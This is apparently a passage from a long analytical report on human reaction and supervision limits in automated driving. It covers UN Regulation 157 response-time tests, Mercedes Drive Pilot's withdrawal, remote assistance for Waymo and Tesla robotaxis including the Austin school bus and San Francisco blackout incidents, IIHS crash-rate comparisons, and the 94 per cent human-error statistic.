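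This comparison with the model driver assumes 3.5-metre lanes and a 2.5-metre-wide lorry that starts in the middle of its lane and moves sideways at 1 m/s. The driver starts judging the risk 0.425 seconds before the wheel reaches the measuring point. The gap closes by 16 metres during the 1.15-second delay and by another 17 while the driver slows to the lorry's speed. The driver therefore needs a gap of 33 metres when starting to judge the risk, which shrinks to 27 by the time the regulation measures it.

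The next table adds two people who respond more slowly but brake in the same way. Their response times also run from when the model driver starts judging the risk.

| | Response time | Smallest gap that avoids a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Car, as the regulation requires | Set by the formula | 21 m |
| Model driver | 1.15 s | 27 m |
| Driver responding to a surprise (Green) | 1.5 s | 32 m |
| Average driver after a takeover request | 2.7 s | 48 m |

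With a gap of 25 metres, the car would have to avoid a crash that the model driver could not avoid. But if the lorry moved sideways at half the speed, the model driver would have more time to react before the measuring point and would also need a gap of only 21 metres.

The formula's requirement does not apply if the lorry's sideways movement is visible for less than 0.72 seconds before the measuring point, or if the lorry also slows down.

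### A human response time as the pass mark

Comparing the car with a careful driver gives regulators a standard that the public can understand. An automated car should avoid any crash that such a driver would have avoided. A fixed model of that driver also lets regulators test thousands of simulated situations and get the same result whenever they repeat a test.

Allowing for the model driver's human delay could excuse a car that should have done better, since a computer does not have to move a foot to the brake. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the car to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and cars are expected to prevent some crashes that the model driver could not. In practice, though, a numerical test is easier to enforce than this general duty.

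The results also depend on how the tester sets up the simulation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the regulation's three types of situation, in which a vehicle cuts in, moves out of the way to reveal another, or brakes suddenly. The effect of the chosen parameters varied with the type of situation, the driver model and the criteria for passing. In the lorry example, too, changing only the lorry's sideways speed removed the difference between the car and the model driver.

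Fixed response times also describe people poorly. The crash recordings showed that real drivers respond sooner when danger builds quickly and later when it is ambiguous. This matters less for a pass mark than for a crash investigation, because an unrealistically fast model driver makes the test stricter for the car. But unlike the first model, real drivers may see that a lorry is catching up with a slower one and ease off before it moves out. The second model captures some of this caution, but only once the vehicle has started to move across.

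A more serious limitation is that a response-time test mainly measures what happens after the car has recognised a danger. Uber's car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify that she was crossing the road. A car could match the model driver in all three of the annex's situations and still misinterpret a danger that a careful person would recognise.

### The end of Mercedes Drive Pilot

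According to the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技 (*全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026), Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in late 2021, making it the first mass-produced conditional automation that owners could legally use on public roads. Nevada and California approved it in 2023. While the system was driving, drivers could watch videos or play games, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes. EVMagz reports that drivers had ten seconds to respond when the system prompted them to take over.

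Mercedes no longer offers it on the new S-Class, unveiled in January 2026, or the updated EQS, the two models that had carried it. In the United States it worked only on certain motorways, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. American customers paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year, and in Germany the option cost €5,000 to €9,000.

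Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the system's value to customers and the difficulty of getting approval state by state. In November 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said a company that launches a technology too early may have to go back and study what customers need (深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026)). He expects Mercedes to skip conditional automation and start producing driverless cars after 2030.

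None of these reasons concerns crashes or failed takeovers. Drive Pilot's withdrawal is evidence that customers saw little value in a system for traffic jams, but we can learn little from it about whether ten seconds is enough. The American version also provided no experience of takeovers at 130 km/h, where the warning matters most.

Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, in cities as well as on motorways. Mercedes markets it as "Level 2++", the kind of label that one of SAE's drafters rejected. The car can drive itself in many more places, but because the system is driver assistance, customers lose the right to look away and the guaranteed ten-second warning. The main risk for the human supervisor has changed from taking over slowly after watching a film to watching an obstacle approach and waiting for the car to act, as drivers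 did on Volvo's test track.

### What the newer UN rules change

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a much broader framework for automated driving, which covers city streets as well as motorways and includes driverless cars. The framework consists of a global technical regulation and a draft UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) gave notice of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of that date.

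Under the new framework, manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor their cars in use and report problems. The standard is still a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests, as the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explain. This suits a technology that has to work in many settings, though outsiders will find a manufacturer's safety argument harder to check than a ten-second minimum.

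In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC, the European road safety group, proposed several changes to handovers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver is not properly engaged when the time available for the handover runs out, the car would have to abandon the handover and bring itself to a safe state. It would also have to stop any films or games on its own screens as soon as the handover begins. Regulation 157 already contains similar requirements, but it sets a minimum of ten seconds, while the proposals refer only to "the time available".

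Other proposals go further than Regulation 157. Drivers would have to be physically positioned to use the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. They could look at any of several areas that matter for driving. The car would give up control gradually as the driver took over, and could take it back if the driving became unsafe. This would help drivers who hastily grab the wheel after two seconds, and it fits the evidence that steering takes several more seconds to settle.

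China helped draft the global regulation and is preparing mandatory national standards based on it. The standards will set more detailed requirements for conditional automation, driverless operation, and user training and information, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

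## Remote staff who help driverless taxis

Nobody in a driverless taxi has to be ready to take over, but the companies that run the taxis still employ people who help the cars from an office, sometimes on another continent. How much these workers' limits in perception and response time matter depends on the job they do.

### Answering, driving and watching

In remote assistance, a person answers a car's request for information or advice. For example, a car that has stopped at an unusual road closure may need advice on which way round is open. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares the job to that of a dispatcher who advises human lorry drivers. The car stays in control, and if nobody answers, it should reach safety by itself, for instance by pulling off the motorway. A late answer should therefore delay the car without endangering anyone.

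In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network connection. Like a driver in the car, the remote driver has to notice a hazard and respond before the car reaches it, but the connection adds a delay in each direction. Safety depends on a fast response unless the car is moving slowly enough to stop almost at once.

In fleet monitoring, a person watches many cars for signs of trouble. A fast response matters little if the monitor only has to notice a power cut or send a tow truck, but a great deal if the company relies on them to spot hazards that the software has missed. The monitor would then face the same decline in vigilance as Mackworth's volunteers, while watching several cars at once.

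Remote assistance avoids that problem because nobody has to watch for rare events. But staff can help only if the software detects that something is unclear. If it misinterprets a scene without detecting any uncertainty, it doesn't request help.

### How Waymo's agents work

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven American companies. Waymo's reply describes a shared pool of agents. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a free agent with the right training, sometimes even if the car could confidently continue without help. The agent looks at the scene, answers and returns to the pool. On average this takes "a matter of seconds", including the network delay. The car remains in control while it waits, and it usually resolves the situation before the answer arrives.

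Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. In others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject the path or wait before taking it. In a video Waymo published, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that would let a specially trained agent move a car out of traffic at 2 mph (3 km/h) if it stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

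Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American staff handled collisions, dealings with the police and other complicated events. The median one-way network delay was about 0.15 seconds for the American centres and 0.25 seconds for those in the Philippines.

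A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how driverless cars and remote staff divide the work. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo argues that a raw count would mislead because its cars resolve most of their questions alone. That is a reason to publish both how often staff step in and how many questions the cars resolve alone. Without both numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on people.

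### Tesla's remote operators and on-board monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Tesla's reply to Markey describes remote operators in Austin and Palo Alto who, like Waymo's agents, wait for a request from the car or a passenger. Once connected, they can do more than Waymo's agents. They can change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. The car must be stationary before remote driving begins, and the software then limits its speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

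When the service opened, a Tesla employee also rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. A monitor in the car sees the road with no network delay, but has no steering wheel or pedals and must stay alert through long, uneventful trips. Tesla did not mention these monitors in its reply to Markey, so the reply does not show how much the service relied on them. Tesla also gave no figures for network delay, which matter more for a company whose staff may drive the cars remotely.

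### What a delay costs at 50 km/h

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second. The table compares network delays with the time people in the Delft video experiment needed to take in a traffic scene. The figure for May Mobility, another of the seven companies, comes from Markey's office.

| | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's American centres, median delay | 0.15 s | 2.1 m |
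| Waymo's centres abroad, median delay | 0.25 s | 3.5 m |
| May Mobility, worst delay | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |
| Counting the cars in a scene | 7 s | 97 m |
| Placing them accurately | 12 s | 167 m |

Network delay slows a remote driver's response twice, because the picture takes time to arrive and the command takes time to travel back. Suppose each takes 0.25 seconds and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise. With hard braking, the car would need about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 10 metres from Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h). Markey's office cites research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office says nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance.

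Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, partly because of the longer delay. Moving them to the United States would save 0.1 seconds, or 1.4 metres of travel at 50 km/h, but agents in any location need far longer than that to understand the scene.

Switching between cars makes the work harder. Unlike a driver who has been following the traffic, a remote agent starts again with every request, as the Delft participants did with every clip, and the next car may be in a different city. But the participants had to reconstruct the whole scene, while an agent may only have to say whether a lane is closed, often for a car that is standing still. Someone who had to start driving a moving car remotely would need to know much more about its surroundings, and at 50 km/h the car could travel 100 metres or more before they did.

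### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can give a wrong answer even to a narrow question. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

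Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither looks like a good explanation. The licence question applies to Waymo's overseas staff, who need only a local licence, and this agent was in Michigan. The bus was already displaying its signals when the car stopped, so an image a fraction of a second old would also have shown them. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account in March.

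The Austin incident weakens the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice, because the car was obeying the law until it received the remote worker's answer. A car can reject a path with a cyclist in it because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question its software could not resolve.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

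On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out almost a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that they could go, and waited for the reply. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual and replies took longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

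Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though ordinary congestion caused some of them. SFCTA, the county transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

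Stopping kept the cars from entering a junction at the wrong moment, but it also obstructed other people. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to KQED, an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. A state law requires companies to meet a 30-second limit for answering such calls by July 2026.

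Queueing theory explains how waiting times can rise so suddenly. If *N* agents take an average of *s* seconds per request, they can answer *N*/*s* requests a second. For requests that arrive at random, a standard formula gives

average wait = *P* × *s* / (*N* × (1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the share of the agents' capacity in use and *P* is the chance that all of them are busy. Take 70 agents and an invented average of 30 seconds per request, which lets them answer 140 a minute. At 90 per cent of capacity, cars wait little more than a second on average. At 99 per cent they wait nearly 40 seconds. Above 100 per cent the backlog keeps growing. If 168 requests arrive every minute, 560 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the next one to ask waits four minutes.

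One agent for 43 cars can therefore be enough while the cars run into trouble at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of them have the same problem at once. Answering each car separately may also fail to clear the jam. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first.

Waymo says it has improved its staffing for such events, but its main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request confirmation from staff. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights surge, and they can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.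 Reducing requests prevents a backlog but also removes a human check, so the change is an improvement only if the software judges such junctions well.

### Crash rates without a driver

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real question is whether a robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide some independent evidence in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

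Companies had to report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read 736 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They kept 22 per cent, including the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver on board.

| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
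|---|---|---|
| Crash involvements | 64 | 900,509 |
| Miles driven | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Rate per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 per cent. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

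Deciding which crashes people would report is subjective, though including the doubtful cases makes Waymo's record look worse. Differences between roads are a bigger concern. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers excluded motorways for both groups but lacked the mileage figures needed to adjust for speed limits. The human rate represents how people actually drive, including drunk and distracted drivers, and a consistently careful driver would have a lower rate.

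The study found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. None of the crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so this is weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

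These results are good evidence that Waymo could remove the person from the driver's seat in these cities and still have fewer crashes than human drivers. They do not show that the cars would be as safe without remote staff, because Waymo uses them. They also do not show whether a supervisor in the car would have prevented some of the 64 crashes, since Waymo publishes mileage only for trips without one. A crash rate also leaves out events such as the illegal pass in Austin and the delayed ambulance in San Francisco.

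Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study period. They later began to, but California barred them from its motorways on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had entered a closed construction area and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update. Remote help is harder to provide in time at motorway speeds. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car covers about 200 metres in the 7 seconds that a newcomer to the scene needs to count the vehicles around it.

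## How limits on understanding and limits on reaction combine

A supervisor can prevent a crash by braking only if

time available > time to see + understand + decide + move + brake

The time available runs from when the hazard becomes visible, or the alarm sounds, until the car would reach the hazard at its present speed. Braking uses *v*/2*a* seconds of this time, where *v* is the closing speed and *a* the deceleration. This is half the time the car actually takes to stop. Hard braking at 8 m/s² uses 2.1 seconds at 120 km/h and 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h. A driver who steers round the hazard needs time for the swerve instead.

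*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an article on driver assistance, gives the same requirement in general terms. Whenever drivers need to intervene, they must have enough time to respond, which can take tens of seconds when the situation requires thought.

The first four stages overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. Adding separate measurements of each stage would overestimate the total time, so the comparison below mostly uses response times that cover all four.

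### The eight cases compared

Unless the entry says otherwise, the time needed is the response time plus the time spent braking hard. The response time is 1.5 seconds for a driver who is already watching and an average from experiments for one who has to take over. Driver assistance on public roads has two rows because its crashes followed two patterns.

| Case | Time available | Time needed | Stage that failed | Who set the time available |
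|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes, manual driving | A gap of 1.3 to 2.5 s, and longer if the car ahead brakes gently | 1.0 to 3.2 s to respond, plus braking | Usually none, or seeing if the driver looked away | The driver, by choosing the gap |
| Delft video clips | 1 to 20 s | 3 s for lanes, 7 s for the number of cars, 12 s for positions | Understanding, especially of speeds | Researchers |
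| Munich takeovers at 120 km/h | 5 or 7 s | 4.2 or 5.0 s | Moving, with harsher braking and steering after the shorter warning | Researchers |
| Volvo test track | About 3 s | 2.7 s | Deciding, as drivers waited for the car to act | Researchers |
| Uber crash in Tempe | 3.9 s | 2.6 s | Seeing | The road layout, and Uber, whose car gave no useful warning |
| Autopilot frontal crashes | 5 s or more in 59 of 109 | 3.6 s at 120 km/h | Seeing or deciding | The road and the chosen speed |
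| Hand-back behind a lorry in China | 0.9 s if the lorry was doing 80 km/h | 3.0 s | None, as the time was too short | The carmaker |
| UN Regulation 157 at 130 km/h | At least 10 s before the car begins to stop | 5.0 s on average, about 11 s to steady the steering | No recorded failure, but little margin for understanding | Regulators |
| Waymo's remote assistance | No fixed limit while the car waits | Seconds, or minutes in a queue | Understanding, in the school bus case | Waymo |

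In ordinary driving, drivers can give themselves more time to respond by keeping a longer gap or slowing down. In most of the other cases, someone else decided how much time there would be long before the emergency.

The margins were also small when drivers had enough time. On Volvo's track, a typical driver who was watching and braked had only about 0.3 seconds to spare.

### How each stage changes the others

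At higher speeds, looming gives a driver less warning and braking takes longer. Under the lower threshold used earlier, a driver approaching a stationary car at 60 km/h has 5.0 seconds between first seeing the gap close and having to brake hard. At 120 km/h the driver has 2.2 seconds, less than half as long to see, understand, decide and move. Under the higher threshold, the driver has 1.3 seconds at 60 km/h and none at 120 km/h.

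Drivers given less warning act sooner, but with less knowledge of the traffic around them. An experiment by Wu and colleagues, listed by Liang and colleagues, tested four warning times at 60 km/h. With 3 seconds of warning, drivers took over after 2.07 seconds on average. With 11 seconds, they took over after 3.47, so they used only 1.4 of the 8 extra seconds before acting. The drivers with the 3-second warning had 0.93 seconds left when they first steered or braked, which is too little to stop by braking hard from that speed. People in the Delft experiment also needed longer than 2.07 seconds to know reliably which lanes the other cars were in. A designer who judged warnings by takeover time alone would still prefer the 3-second one.

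Attention comes before all the other stages, so looking away delays each of them. In the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez looked up with one second left, whereas an attentive operator would have had 3.9 seconds. A driver who looks up late also has to respond more urgently, with less time to understand the scene before acting.

Delays also accumulate if the same people are slow at every stage. For two stages A and B,

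variance of the total = σ_A² + σ_B² + 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where σ is the standard deviation of each stage and ρ the correlation between them. Take the invented group of drivers used earlier, whose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. Give them another stage, such as completing a lane change, with the same mean and spread. The total averages 6 seconds whatever the correlation. If speed at one stage has nothing to do with speed at the other, one driver in 100 takes longer than about 13 seconds. If the slowest drivers at one stage are also the slowest at the other, that figure rises to about 16.

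Real drivers probably fall somewhere in between. On Volvo's track, the drivers who crashed were generally later at each step, but those who trusted the car most fell behind only after the first sign of surprise. Liang and colleagues suggest that drivers who take longer to respond typically also need a longer buffer for the manoeuvre, because heavy traffic or a high mental workload lengthens both. They add that this still needs testing.

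### When fewer failures lead to more crashes

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) treat the car and its supervisor as one system. The system's failure rate on the road includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the fraction of those failures that the supervisor does not handle properly. They argue that supervising becomes harder as the automation improves, so a company testing cars on public roads has to show that people can supervise the particular pattern of failures its cars produce.

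An invented example shows how the product can rise. It counts every missed failure as a crash.

| Failures needing intervention | Failures per 100,000 km | Share missed | Crashes per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 km | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| One per 10,000 km | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| One per 100,000 km | 1 | 100% | 1 |

When failures become ten times rarer, crashes increase only if the share missed grows more than tenfold, which here means above 20 per cent. That is possible only if supervisors originally missed fewer than one failure in ten. The last row shows that once failures are rare enough, the crash rate stays below its starting level even if the supervisor misses all of them. Crashes are therefore most likely to increase while the driver still has to intervene fairly often, but no longer often enough to stay alert.

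### The direction is clearer than the size

Experiments suggest that people supervise automation less well when it is reliable. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored it for malfunctions. They were much worse at catching the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between low and high every ten minutes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working without automation.

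The same seems to hold in cars. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) found in a simulator experiment that people had better situation awareness on drives where the automation failed than on drives without errors. On the drives with failures, they also looked less at the screen they were using for another task.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether people miss more road hazards when hazards are rare. They showed participants dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that required an immediate response. When 10 per cent of the clips did, participants missed 36.6 per cent of the hazards. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 56.9 per cent. They could still tell hazards from ordinary scenes about as well, but they were less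 willing to report a hazard. Telling participants beforehand that people tend to miss rare hazards made no significant difference.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data using other drivers' ratings of each clip and found that the effect persisted for serious hazards. Among the most dangerous quarter of hazards, participants who received feedback on their answers missed at least twice as many when hazards appeared in 4 per cent of clips as when they appeared in half.

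In the comparison between 10 and 1 per cent, a tenfold drop in hazards raised the share missed only about 1.6-fold. If supervisors in the invented example behaved the same way, they would miss 3.1 per cent of hazards instead of 2 per cent, and crashes would fall from 2 to 0.3 per 100,000 km. On those figures, more reliable automation would greatly reduce crashes despite the loss of attention.

But the ratio may not apply to supervised driving. Participants already missed more than a third of the hazards in the 10 per cent condition, so the miss rate could not have risen tenfold. Even in the 1 per cent condition they encountered about five hazards in half an hour, while a driver whose car fails once in 10,000 km may wait months for the next failure. Participants were also looking for hazards the whole time and had no phone to distract them.

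The effect of rarity may also depend on feedback. In a version of the experiment that never told participants whether they were right, Kosovicheva and colleagues found no significant effect, although Song and Wolfe found a small one in the same data. Drivers may give themselves similar feedback, for instance when they brake and then realise they did not need to.

To estimate the effect on real roads, researchers would need to know how often drivers have to intervene in cars of differing reliability, and how often they succeed. Crash reports cover only some of the failed interventions. Researchers would also have to follow the same drivers for months, because trust changes with experience.

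### A model of the first seconds after a takeover

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, built a simulated driver in which several human limits act at once. Their aim was to let a car recognise a dangerous takeover early enough to help. Bounded rationality is the idea that people choose sensibly within limits on their information, time and thinking. The model assumes three such limits:

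- The driver misjudges distances to other vehicles by a random amount. The typical error grows with distance, up to a cap of at most 5 metres.
- The driver is averse to looming. The program subtracts *c* × tanh(1/τ) from the simulated driver's reward, where τ is the estimated time to collision and *c* is the strength of the aversion.
- The driver's actions reach the controls after a delay of up to 2 seconds.

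The program learned to drive on simulated motorways by trial and error, first without these limits and then with them. During a takeover, it finds the strength of each limit that best reproduces the real driver's behaviour over the last half-second. It then simulates the next three seconds and checks for a collision. It repeats this as the takeover continues, so the simulated driver can become more or less capable from moment to moment.

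The data came from 41 people with an average age of 23, who each made 32 takeovers in a simulator at Tongji University in Shanghai. Their car approached roadworks at 100 km/h, and they had 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds to brake and move into a lane where traffic was slower. Before each takeover they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. The researchers tested the model on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. These were about 57 per cent of all the collisions, which implies that roughly 350 of the 1,312 takeovers, or more than a quarter, ended in one.

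The table shows the share of the 200 collisions that each method predicted in time.

| Warning before impact | Adaptive model | Same type of program without human limits | Assuming constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 s | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

Every takeover in the test ended in a collision, so a program that always predicted a crash would have scored 100 per cent. The results therefore cannot show how often the model would raise a false alarm. Even a correct warning two seconds ahead gives the driver little time to change course, so the predictions would be more useful for automatic braking or steering.

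Sun and colleagues also compared the inferred limits with eye-tracking data. The driver's gaze was usually abnormal when the inferred distance perception was unusually poor. But they counted any overlap in time as a match, and at least a third of the recording met their definition of abnormal gaze, so chance could explain many of the matches.

In one crash, the driver had 8 seconds of warning and braked after about one second, an excellent takeover time. The driver then moved into the right lane and, 9.4 seconds after taking over, collided with a vehicle approaching from behind. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds ahead and estimated that the driver's perception was becoming less reliable. But it can represent only a misjudged distance to that vehicle, so it cannot account for the possibility that the driver never looked in the mirror.

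### Hazards within and beyond a driver's reach

The fastest drivers respond in about 0.75 seconds. Hard braking from 120 km/h then requires the distance the car would cover in another 2.1 seconds at that speed, so nobody can stop for a stationary hazard that first appears less than about 2.8 seconds ahead. Swerving one lane at 7 m/s², close to the tyres' limit, takes 1.4 seconds, which lowers the minimum to about 2.2 seconds if the driver knows the next lane is clear.

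By this standard, no driver could have responded in time to the hand-back behind the lorry, even allowing for the lorry's own speed. But drivers had ample time to respond in the 19 Autopilot crashes where the hazard was visible for at least ten seconds. Pipkorn's follow-up experiment showed that the Volvo obstacle was also avoidable.

Some drivers can handle other failures, but most cannot. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which the automation switched off without warning and 75 per cent of participants could not keep the car in its lane. The rest succeeded, so the task was possible, but a carmaker could not rely on drivers to do it.

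The answer can also depend on when an investigator starts timing. In the Chinese lorry crash, an investigator who starts at the hand-back will find that the system left too little time, while one who starts when the lorry came into view will find that the driver missed an opportunity, and both findings can be correct.

Remote assistance is different because the car can stop and wait, which removes the deadline. In the school bus case, the agent answered wrongly even though no hazard was approaching.

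## Why a finding of human error does not make the next car safer

Safety campaigns have long told the public that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. The figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary of a survey of American crashes. An earlier study, from 1979, found that driver error contributes to 92.6 per cent of accidents, according to Green's website Visual Expert. Designers can learn little from NHTSA's figure about what to change, because nobody counted how many of the crashes a different car, road or warning would have prevented.

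### What a critical reason is

From 2005 to 2007, researchers tried to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene, interviewed drivers and witnesses, and normally chose one "critical reason" for each crash. NHTSA defines this as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and it is often the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. In a sample of 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million, the researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 per cent, a vehicle in 2 per cent and the road or weather in 2 per cent. In the rest, the critical reason was unknown. NHTSA warns that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor an assignment of fault.

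An example in NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) shows how much the choice of critical reason can leave out. On a wet day, a woman accelerated her pickup to pass a minivan on a bend where the road narrowed from four lanes to three. The pickup spun into a concrete wall. Its rear tyres had 0.8 mm of tread, half the usual legal minimum. NHTSA uses the case to illustrate vehicle deficiency, but the critical reason was driving too fast for the conditions, so the crash is counted in the 94 per cent attributed to drivers.

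The researchers sometimes assigned the critical reason to something other than the driver, such as the road when a woman drove past a stop sign that leaves had completely covered. But because they assigned only one reason to each crash, the shares have to add up to 100 per cent, even if several things each had to go wrong for a crash to happen. If the driver looked away and the car failed to brake for a stopped vehicle in each of 100 crashes, an investigator could assign all 100 to the driver, even though working automatic brakes might have prevented every one.

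The survey was also better at finding drivers' mistakes than cars' faults. Researchers interviewed the drivers but mostly inspected the vehicles from outside, so the faults they found were mainly visible ones such as worn tyres. NHTSA says the results may not represent problems inside the vehicle. A similar inspection of Uber's car in Tempe would have missed that the software kept discarding the pedestrian's path, and researchers would probably have recorded the operator's distraction as the critical reason.

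The survey is more useful to designers when it describes the kind of error. Of the crashes assigned to drivers, 41 per cent involved a failure to recognise the danger, 33 per cent a poor decision and 11 per cent poor control of the car. Congress wanted the survey partly to help evaluate crash-avoidance technology, and a warning or automatic braking might address a failure to recognise danger. In Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network, a road safety group, argues that using the headline figure alone keeps communities from adopting better policies and designs.

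Automated cars would prevent only the crashes in which the software did better than the driver, and they would add any that the software caused. The 94 per cent figure therefore does not mean that they would prevent 94 per cent of crashes. A survey of crashes also leaves out the times a driver prevented one.

### The jobs that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why removing most of a person's work can make the rest harder. Her main examples were chemical plants and other industrial processes. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

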